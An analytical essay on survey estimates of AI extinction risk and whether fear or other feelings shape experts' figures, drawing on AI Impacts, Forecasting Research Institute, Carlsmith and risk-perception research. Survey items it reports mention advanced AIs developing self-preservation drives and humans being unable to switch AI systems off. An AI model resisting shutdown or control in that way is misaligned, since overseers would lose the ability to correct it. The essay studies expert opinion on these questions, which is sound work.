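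Someone who answered 10% might give extinction itself 1% and the other 9% to futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. News reports often omit this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that the headlines after the third survey were about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 14%, the remaining 26% must have averaged about 51%. An answer near 50% could come from a careful argument, from terror, or from someone who says "fifty-fifty" when she has no idea.

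### Who replies, and how medians jump

Nine out of ten people invited to take the survey did not reply, so feeling could have influenced who responded even if it influenced nobody's estimate. Suppose a third of all machine learning researchers would answer 10% or more, and that they are twice as likely as others to reply to a survey about the future of AI. They would then make up half of the respondents, which is roughly what AI Impacts found. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences, and those researchers may be more or less worried than their colleagues.

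Self-selection can have a large effect on these estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience's answers at Harvard to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before anyone had spoken, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The change of wording and the use of answer bands may have contributed to these high figures, but people who spend an evening on this subject are also unlikely to be typical.

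| Survey | Researchers in the survey | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of advanced AI | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of advanced AI | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gave extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Between the last two rows, just over a year apart, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests that researchers did not become twice as worried. If most people answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts gradually, then jump to 10% once half the sample answers 10% or more.

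*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of machine learning researchers conducted in 2019, found a median probability of only 2% for the extinction outcome. However, 11% of respondents were certain that advanced AI would turn out well, giving no probability to a neutral or bad outcome, which the paper suggests could be overconfidence. Fondness for the technology is an obvious possible explanation for such certainty about something nobody has built, although some respondents may just have answered in a hurry.

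### A narrower question with a higher answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording of the two variants used in the third survey. One added "within the next 100 years" to the main question. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" rather than by AI advances in general.

The question about control had the highest median, at 10%, judging by elimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that one question in 2023 had a median of 10% and the others 5%, but not which one. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives 5% for both the main question and the 100-year version (it calls the medians means). Only 38% of researchers gave 10% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome, so the median for that question must also have been below 10%,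 which leaves the question about control.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Someone who gives 4% to extinction through loss of control and another 3% to extinction through deliberate misuse should answer 4% to the narrow question and 7% to the broad one. Nobody can consistently give the narrow question a higher answer than the broad one. So if the people who got each version held the same beliefs, the median for the narrow question should have been no higher than the median for the broad one.

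Each researcher saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. The groups should have had similar beliefs if the versions were assigned at random. The result for the 100-year version was more coherent. Extinction within a century can't be more likely than extinction at any time, and the mean was lower, at 14.4% according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

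The effect of mentioning control was also smaller than a doubling suggests. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The 51.4% must belong to the question about control, since a median of 10% means about half the answers were at least that high. Mentioning control therefore raised the share of researchers answering 10% or more by at most about ten percentage points, and perhaps by far less. In 2024 the mean for the main question was almost the same as the mean for all three versions together, but the versions could still have differed, because higher answers about control could have offset lower ones about the next 100 years.

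### Why might mentioning control raise the answer?

Anna's calculation shows how a careful person could give a higher answer to the narrow question without being influenced by feeling. Her 10% was already the probability that loss of control will cause extinction, and the last step in calculating it was a 50% chance that nobody regains control in time. But she could also read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if control were lost, and then she would answer 50%. Only a few researchers reading it that way would be enough to raise the median.

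Other researchers may have understood the question and been reminded of a risk they had overlooked. Like the car mechanics who missed the gaps in their diagram, a researcher asked about "future AI advances" may think of misuse and accidents but forget about systems that resist correction. If someone then mentions control, she has good reason to raise her estimate, because her answer to the broad question mistakenly left out that route to extinction.

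Feeling could also be responsible. The phrase "human inability to control" suggests helplessness, and those who first measured dread found that people tend to dread hazards they can't control. The phrase might make a researcher uneasy, and her unease might make extinction seem more likely. This would resemble the clinicians' reaction to Mr Jones, if frightening images explain that reaction.

Alternatively, respondents may have had no belief for the wording to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts by Field, found that many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Someone who has never thought about the question has to produce a number in a few seconds, and may repeat one she has read.

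Copying other people's estimates can be enough to produce a plausible figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Their median was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers'. According to the paper, the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts, and the choices their developers made. A researcher who remembers that "experts say 5 or 10%" could arrive at her figure in much the same way. Feeling would then have influenced her figure only if it had influenced the people she was copying.

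### Wording matters even more for calmer questions

The same surveys contain a much larger inconsistency about dates. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when it will be possible to automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The researchers' answers differed widely depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations. In 2024, they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2042, and of doing every occupation by 2098. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found a gap of 69 years, between 2047 and 2116. Portfolio reports that the team doesn't know why the gap is so wide, though differences in the definitions and in the lead-up to each question may be part of the reason.

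Perhaps "every occupation" made people think of priests and nannies, or of laws that protect jobs. Dread seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than half a century between the two dates, since both questions describe much the same future. If wording can shift a fairly unemotional forecast this much, a modest shift in the extinction figure is poor evidence of feeling.

The same people's answers to two questions about disaster are similarly puzzling. Everyone in the 2023 survey got one of the extinction questions and a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity. The survey gives extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so extremely bad outcomes should be at least as likely as extinction. But 38% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, while 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the extinction question, gave extinction or disempowerment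 at least that chance.

A reader of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that such answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. A more ordinary explanation is the layout of the question about overall effects. Respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who has given 20% to human flourishing and 25% to a moderately good future has less left for the worst outcome. The extinction questions mentioned only the disaster. The good outcomes on the list could have made researchers feel more hopeful, but they could equally have reminded them of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked.

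### Superforecasters and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, also collected extinction figures. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast catastrophes and other long-run events. Williams and the institute describe the participants as 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on earlier questions.

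IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives a single figure of "near 3 per cent" for extinction from AI this century, but the participants disagreed a good deal. The experts thought extinction more likely than the superforecasters did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of all participants' estimates for AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

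Early studies of nuclear power found the reverse, with specialists the calmer group. Fondness for their field can't explain why experts on a danger would think it more likely. Fear could, and so could self-selection, because people who already think a catastrophe likely have more reason to study it. The superforecasters may also be wrong, because they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years and have no more feedback on extinction than anyone else.

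The institute put some of the same questions to college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States, and found that their estimates differed enormously depending on whether they answered with a percentage or with odds. In a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised everyone involved.

Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. If the form instead says "1 in" and leaves a space, she may write a million. That is 0.0001%, or 10,000 times lower than her other answer, but she meant "very unlikely" both times and could have been equally frightened, or equally calm. The forensic clinicians who gave lower probabilities when their answer scale had more small values may have done the same thing.

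The test was part of the survey of the public, so it can't show how the tournament's experts would have reacted. The employee expected the effect to be weaker for them, because most had already thought their views through, and for superforecasters, because they are more fluent with probabilities. Both reasons are sensible, but the clinicians were also experts, and their training didn't prevent the effect. The first reason also applies much less to machine learning researchers who have rarely thought about extinction than to experts who joined a tournament about it.

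### The newer panel

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In late spring 2026, the institute asked members about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg concluded that AI will "probably not" kill us all, but considered the odds worryingly high.

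An answer to that question isn't comparable with an AI Impacts figure. The panel's question would count a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, even though that isn't extinction. It would leave out a permanent loss of human power without deaths, which AI Impacts includes. The panel also forecasts less extreme harms. For example, if AI progress is rapid, its experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

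*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divided the variation in experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Averaged over all the questions, each source accounted for about half of the variation. A survey that collects one number per person measures only the disagreement.

Yet the uncertainty lets wording and feeling influence the answers. Suppose two researchers both say 10%, but one has thought hard and would defend only answers between 8% and 12%, while the other would be comfortable with anything from 1% to 40%. A frightening news story could move the second researcher to 30% without her feeling that she had changed her mind. We couldn't tell from their identical answers which of them was more open to influence.

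Even the Forecasting Research Institute has misread one of its own questions. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a correction under its *Introducing LEAP*, the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could have answered 23% because she expected 23% of her colleagues to choose the "rapid" scenario.

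### Hope, concern and fear

In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought that advanced AI was more likely to have good effects than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together. If researchers had based their extinction estimates on a general feeling about AI, the optimists should have thought disaster very unlikely.

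This is some evidence against a strong affect heuristic, but 5% is a low threshold. A form with five boxes encourages people to put something in each, so a confident optimist may have written 5 in the last box just to avoid leaving it empty. A better test would be whether enthusiasm for AI predicts lower extinction figures among people who weren't given such a form.

Researchers' views on policy don't seem to come from fear either. In 2024, only 34% thought a slower pace of AI development would be best over the next five years, and another 34% preferred a faster one. Since 51% gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%, about a sixth of the researchers must have given such a figure without wanting AI to slow down, if the people who answered the two questions were alike. Fear usually makes people want to avoid a thing even when they think it is safe, as nervous flyers do, whereas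 these researchers seem to think AI is dangerous without wanting to slow it down. However, some may think that the benefits are worth the risk or that a slowdown would give the lead to someone less careful.

Most researchers have a bigger worry than extinction. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write anything they liked. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and rarely think about it. Intense dread is therefore unlikely to be the source of most of the figures, though a faint liking for AI or unease about it could still influence them.

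The ratings of concern don't necessarily measure feeling, because AI Impacts asks how much concern a scenario deserves, and a calm researcher could answer "extreme". The same problem affects *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks for probability, severity and overall concern during three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the risks, though losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. If an expert rates her concern by combining probability with severity, the rating will closely follow her probabilities even if she feels nothing.

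None of these surveys measured how frightened or excited people were when they gave a probability of extinction. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) comes closer, with a questionnaire on which researchers and students rate from 1 to 10 how far they agree that "I fear artificial intelligence" and that AI "will destroy humankind". A rating isn't a probability, since someone could choose 3 because she thinks the chance is 30% or because she mildly disagrees. And if the people who feared AI most also agreed most strongly that it would destroy humankind, their fear might have raised their estimates or resulted from them.

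## Do alignment researchers worry because their figures are high, or the reverse?

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue intended goals, seem to be more pessimistic and more worried about AI than other machine learning researchers. Suppose one of them, Dana, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 30% and often lies awake thinking about it.

An alignment researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% may have studied the arguments, arrived at that figure and been horrified. Or she may already have been frightened of AI, so that the arguments seemed stronger to her than they would have to a calmer person. The figure and the fear could also share a cause. For example, she might have made friends with people who constantly talk about extinction, and picked up both their estimates and their mood.

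An alignment researcher's estimate is influenced by feeling if worry raised it, but not if she worries only because the estimate is high. The influence could also run both ways, since she might reach a figure calmly, be frightened by it, and then raise it out of fear.

### Who joins the field

Most people in alignment research chose it deliberately. They might have done so because they think AI will probably kill everybody, because the idea terrifies them, or because their friends already work on it. Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety, and the campaigner Joep Meindertsma discuss such reasons in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*. Whichever reason is most common, we would expect the field to be full of worried people with high estimates, and the most worried to give the highest estimates.

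Self-selection can even create a correlation between worry and high estimates when neither affects the other. Suppose that, of 10,000 machine learning researchers, 20% give high estimates of extinction risk and 20% are worried about AI, and that the worried are no more likely than the rest to give high estimates. If those who are worried and also give high estimates are much more likely than the others to move into alignment research, worry and high estimates will be correlated among alignment researchers.

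| Invented group | Researchers | Share who move into alignment | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High figure and worried | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| High figure only | 1,600 | 5% | 80 |
| Worried only | 1,600 | 5% | 80 |
| Neither | 6,400 | 0.5% | 32 |

About 71% of the alignment researchers have high figures, compared with 18% of those who stayed out of the field, and the same percentages are worried. Surveying equal numbers from inside and outside the field would produce a correlation of about 0.27 between worry and high figures, although there was none among the original 10,000. Surveying only alignment researchers would avoid this misleading correlation in this example, but not in general. If either worry or a high figure were enough to bring someone into the field, worried researchers would tend to have lower figures than unworried ones.

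### What alignment researchers have said

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and several institutes. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The mean was about 40%, and individual answers ranged from 2% to 96%.

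These figures cover more than extinction, since even a wonderful future would count if it could have been far better. One respondent who answered 50% added that a narrower reading of the question might lower the answer to 15%. Reading the question differently, with no change in mood, might therefore shift an estimate by more than most of the experiments on feeling have.

Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a similar claim a probability above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations did so for the closest question in the survey. He thinks opinion in the field had partly shifted since his prediction, but he may also have overestimated how pessimistic his colleagues were. That would be an easy mistake, since the respondents with the highest figures also tended to write the most comments.

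Well-known individuals are an even worse guide, because people often get onto lists of estimates for their striking views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom), that range from 0% for the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the danger for decades.

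Alignment researchers also disagree about what would go wrong. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely, and the 75 who replied disagreed considerably. This doesn't show that their sense of danger came before their reasons for it. Engineers can have good reason to think a bridge is unsafe without agreeing on which part will fail.

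### Familiarity and concern

In the more recent *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than estimate probabilities.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
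| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

All the published averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. The gaps in the first two rows are large even for such a small sample. The third row is more surprising, because a tendency towards self-preservation is central to many arguments for alarm, but the safety researchers were only slightly more inclined to expect it. They stood out for doubting that people could switch such a system off.

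Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

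Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. That is possible, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers alone could have produced some of the correlation between familiarity and worry in the sample, since they know the terms and chose to work on safety.

An experiment within the survey gives better evidence about cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Another was an ordinary WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. If fear easily raised these experts' estimates, the vivid scenario should have had more effect than the article. Instead, participants reacted similarly to both, and the slight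 overall shift towards concern could have been due to chance.

But only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Nobody measured whether the scenario frightened anyone, either. It may have put some readers off. One participant dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### Convinced but not yet frightened

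Several researchers have described what they believed and felt at different times, which surveys like Field's can't capture. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood Russell's argument that AI systems might act against human intentions, but hadn't digested what it meant for him emotionally, and he continued to feel good about his work.

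ChatGPT changed Yoshua Bengio's mind over the winter of 2022–23. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but came to give it a 90% chance of arriving in 5 to 20 years. TIME's article *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he took months to adjust, intellectually and emotionally. His fear may have come from his new belief, or ChatGPT may have changed both at once.

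Bengio thinks feeling influenced him before he became worried. He argues that researchers find it painful to consider that their life's work might be destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. If he is right about himself, his earlier calm came partly from feeling, like the happy engineer's 2%. He doesn't claim to be free of bias now. He writes of his love for his young grandchild, and urges people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

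The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent years studying AI risk without feeling that it was real. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he recalls asking a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to picture AI killing everyone. The colleague answered, "whirling knives." Carlsmith met some people who were deeply distressed about AI, but also many who accepted the argument while still expecting, on a gut level, that life would go on as normal. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to his essay, describes a similar delay, followed by a period when gut feeling caught up with explicit belief.

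These people say they believed in the danger before they were afraid of it, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view that alignment researchers believe in the danger because it frightens them. However, they may misremember the order of events, and other feelings could have influenced them. Someone who isn't frightened by an argument may still be drawn to it because it is exciting or because she admires the people who make it.

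### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith had also tried to estimate the risk systematically. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the question into six premises about the years up to 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that can plan and act on their own. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes the last two as the claims that AI systems will permanently disempower all of humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

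With six steps, a slight bias in every step matters even more than it did with Anna's three. If each of the six premises had a probability of 61%, the product would be about 5%. Raising each by ten percentage points would raise the product to 13%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to less than 2%. Someone who felt a little more pessimistic one day could easily make changes of that size without noticing. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

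The choice of steps also matters. A forecaster who lists six things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and gives each a 61% chance, will conclude that extinction has a 5% chance. If she instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each 61%, she will conclude that extinction has a 95% chance. Fear might influence which list she thinks of first, and the arithmetic would look equally careful either way.

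Carlsmith checked his result with a shorter argument of three premises and again got about 5%. He doubted that this guarded much against bias or framing effects, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

A forecaster can also choose the overall probability first and then pick probabilities for the steps that produce it. As an illustration, *The Economics of p(doom)* openly chooses sets of probabilities for four steps to reproduce estimates well-known people had already given. Someone who felt sure the answer was about 30% might do the same without realising it, adjusting each step until the product seemed reasonable.

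### Expecting to be frightened

Carlsmith's expectations about how he would feel led him to think that his 5% estimate was too low. He had put the chance of the relevant kind of AI arriving by 2070 at 65%, so his 5% implied that the chance of catastrophe if it did arrive was about 8% (5 divided by 65). But when he imagined facing billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". He more than doubled his estimate soon after releasing the report.

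He illustrates the reasoning with a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be alarmingly capable. Today, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But suppose she would raise the 20% to 50% once she saw the alarmingly capable model, even if it had done nothing she didn't expect. If she trusts that later judgment, her overall estimate today should be 42%.

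Feeling arguably influenced Carlsmith's revised figure, since he might have kept his 5% if he had expected to feel calm. That doesn't make the revision a mistake. He thinks we should sometimes trust the feelings we would have up close because we would know more by then, just as a soldier at the front knows things about war that a recruit doesn't. He would also want to lower his estimate if he expected to meet advanced AI and find it less frightening than he had thought.

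Carlsmith accepts that this doesn't always work. A woman with a phobia of flying knows she will panic on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of a crash. She would be equally frightened on a safe plane and a dangerous one, so her panic isn't evidence that hers is dangerous. The same test is harder to apply to AI. If Carlsmith would be calmer around a harmless system than a dangerous one, his fear would be useful evidence. But a very intelligent system might frighten him whether or not it was dangerous.

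Other explicit models give different answers. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that averages mislead when the steps are very uncertain. Suppose two steps are each equally likely to have a true probability of 1% or 50%, independently of each other. Their product could be 0.01%, 0.5% (in two of the four cases) or 25%. The average is about 6.5%, but the median is 0.5%. A forecaster who wants the overall chance of catastrophe should use the average. Still, two people who agree on every step and aren't influenced by feeling could report figures that differ by a factor of 13, if one uses the average and the other the median.

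### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

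The two groups barely persuaded each other. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to arguments they had heard during the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

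Both groups thought AI would probably be able to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median estimate was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

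The medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. If a general dread of AI explained the concerned group's figures, we would expect a large gap here too. But dread may influence estimates of the danger to people alive today more than estimates for the distant future, so the smaller gap doesn't rule out dread as the explanation.

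The institute found a more basic difference in how the two groups reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more. Trust in such arguments could be the third factor behind both high figures and worry, because someone convinced by a long argument for extinction has a reason to fear it. However, a reader of the results pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history needs a more elaborate argument than someone who expects the usual pattern to continue. The concerned group's conclusion may therefore have led it to rely on theory, rather than the reverse.

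Another commenter suspected a different bias. If AI safety researchers are right about the danger, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising a figure from 0.1% to 2%. On this view, researchers may keep their figures high because the belief gives their work meaning, even if they aren't afraid. The institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible explanation for the lack of agreement, but the project didn't test it.

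### Should anyone use these figures?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the figures themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call the process behind these figures "pseudo-quantification", which makes speculation look like measurement. Policymakers who read "5%" may assume it has the same kind of basis as a 5% chance of flooding.

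Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. She discloses that she works at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. One use is to locate disagreements. Without numbers, the two groups in the adversarial collaboration could both have said that AI posed a serious risk and never noticed that one group thought catastrophe this century was more than 100 times as likely as the other did.

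Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to reassuring figures. If nobody has a sound basis for 20%, nobody has one for 0.12% either. Governments that refused to use any figure would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and officials' fear or complacency could still influence that decision.

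## Does feeling make an estimate less accurate?

Officials who fear one hazard and are complacent about another will probably spend public money badly. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for decades that governments should guard against this. In *Misfearing* (2006), he writes that people are sometimes afraid when there is little danger and sometimes neglect serious risks, a tendency he calls "misfearing". When an outcome provokes strong feelings, people tend to think about how bad it would be and forget how unlikely it is. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed giving authority to experts whom politicians can't easily pressure, and having them compare costs with benefits.

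Suppose a town can afford either to filter a chemical out of its water or to rebuild a road junction, but not both. The chemical kills about one resident every 50 years, and crashes at the junction kill one every year. If the residents dread chemicals but are used to traffic, they may choose the filter. About 49 more people would then die over 50 years than if they had rebuilt the junction.

We can discount the residents' dread here because somebody has counted the deaths. *Heuristics structure and pervade formal risk assessment* (MacGillivray, 2014) points out that Sunstein wants governments to rely on experts' analyses, not on the experts' perceptions. An AI researcher who answers a survey question about extinction in half a minute has given a perception, so Sunstein's argument is no reason to trust her figure. It might support trusting a long calculation like Carlsmith's if the inputs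 were sound.

Formal analysis can also be wrong for reasons other than feeling. MacGillivray describes the rules of thumb that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses to assess chemicals. One is to reject companies' toxicity studies unless they follow approved laboratory practices and test methods. The rule was a response to sloppy and even fraudulent work by private laboratories, and it makes it harder for companies to play down the risks of their products. But approved methods can be less sensitive than the newest ones, so the rule could lead the agency to miss a real danger. MacGillivray thinks nobody can assess risks without such rules, and that they cause trouble when people treat them as laws. He doesn't conclude that experts' analyses are no better than the public's impressions.

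### Can analysis do without feeling?

Slovic and colleagues doubt that people can use analysis rationally without some guidance from feeling. They draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that we learn to attach good and bad feelings to images of possible outcomes, and that these feelings make our decisions quicker and better. People who lack such feelings because of certain kinds of brain damage make worse decisions.

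A lack of feeling can also distort how healthy people use numbers. In one of Slovic's studies, people judged whether an airport should buy equipment for crash landings. One group read that it could save 150 lives, and another that it could save 98% of 150 lives. The second group supported the purchase more strongly, although 98% of 150 is only 147. Slovic and colleagues think that saving 150 lives seems good in a vague way, whereas 98% of anything is obviously close to the maximum. They also describe a numbness to large losses, which makes the difference between no deaths and one death feel greater than the difference between 500 deaths and 600.

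This is a good reason not to want officials who feel nothing about catastrophes, but it is mainly about how much an outcome matters to people. Someone unmoved by the idea of eight billion deaths may do too little to prevent them and still be right that their probability is 1%. Damasio's patients don't show that frightened people are better at estimating probabilities.

Slovic and colleagues accept that feeling can mislead people, and in one of their main examples it makes a danger seem smaller. Cigarette advertisements surround smoking with pleasant images, which probably lowers people's sense of the risk. Most young people who start smoking give the risk little thought and expect to stop soon. In one survey, more than 85% of adult smokers said they wouldn't start if they could live their lives again. Regulators who discounted only fear would not correct this kind of error.

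### Values and probabilities

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticize Sunstein more directly in *Fear of Democracy*. They argue that many of the fears he calls irrational express people's cultural values. If so, handing the decision to experts corrects the public's factual mistakes but also takes away the public's say in what kind of society the law should support.

In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), Kahan uses gun control as an example. After a school shooting, people with egalitarian values tend to picture the dead children and conclude that guns are more dangerous than they had thought. People with individualist values tend to picture teachers who could have stopped the killer if the law had let them carry guns, and conclude that gun control is more dangerous. In a survey Kahan cites, 87% of those who opposed more gun control said that taking guns from law-abiding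 citizens would be wrong even if gun control greatly reduced crime, so a better estimate of deaths would not have changed their minds.

Kahan also disputes the idea that people rely on feeling only because they lack information. He predicted that feeling would matter more to people who knew something about a technology, because they could see how it bore on their values. He and his colleagues surveyed the public about nanotechnology, and he reports that the results supported his prediction. About 80% of the participants had previously heard little or nothing about it, so even the better-informed were far from being experts. But Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, think cultural worldviews pervade experts' risk assessments too.

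Sunstein replies that people pick up such beliefs from those around them because they have limited time and ability to work things out themselves. On this view, culture is one cause of misfearing, not an alternative explanation for people's fears.

Kahan's argument is a stronger defence of the public's right to decide than of its estimates. Whether armed teachers would save lives doesn't depend on anybody's values. A person can reasonably think freedom is worth a certain risk and still badly misjudge the risk's size. Values matter even less to estimates of human extinction, since few people would welcome it. They could affect answers to the AI Impacts question, though, because it also covers "severe disempowerment", and people may disagree about whether a comfortable life under machine control would count.

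### Erring on the side of least drama

Experts may also give estimates that are too low because alarming conclusions seem unprofessional. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) call this "erring on the side of least drama" in *Climate change prediction*. They argue that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

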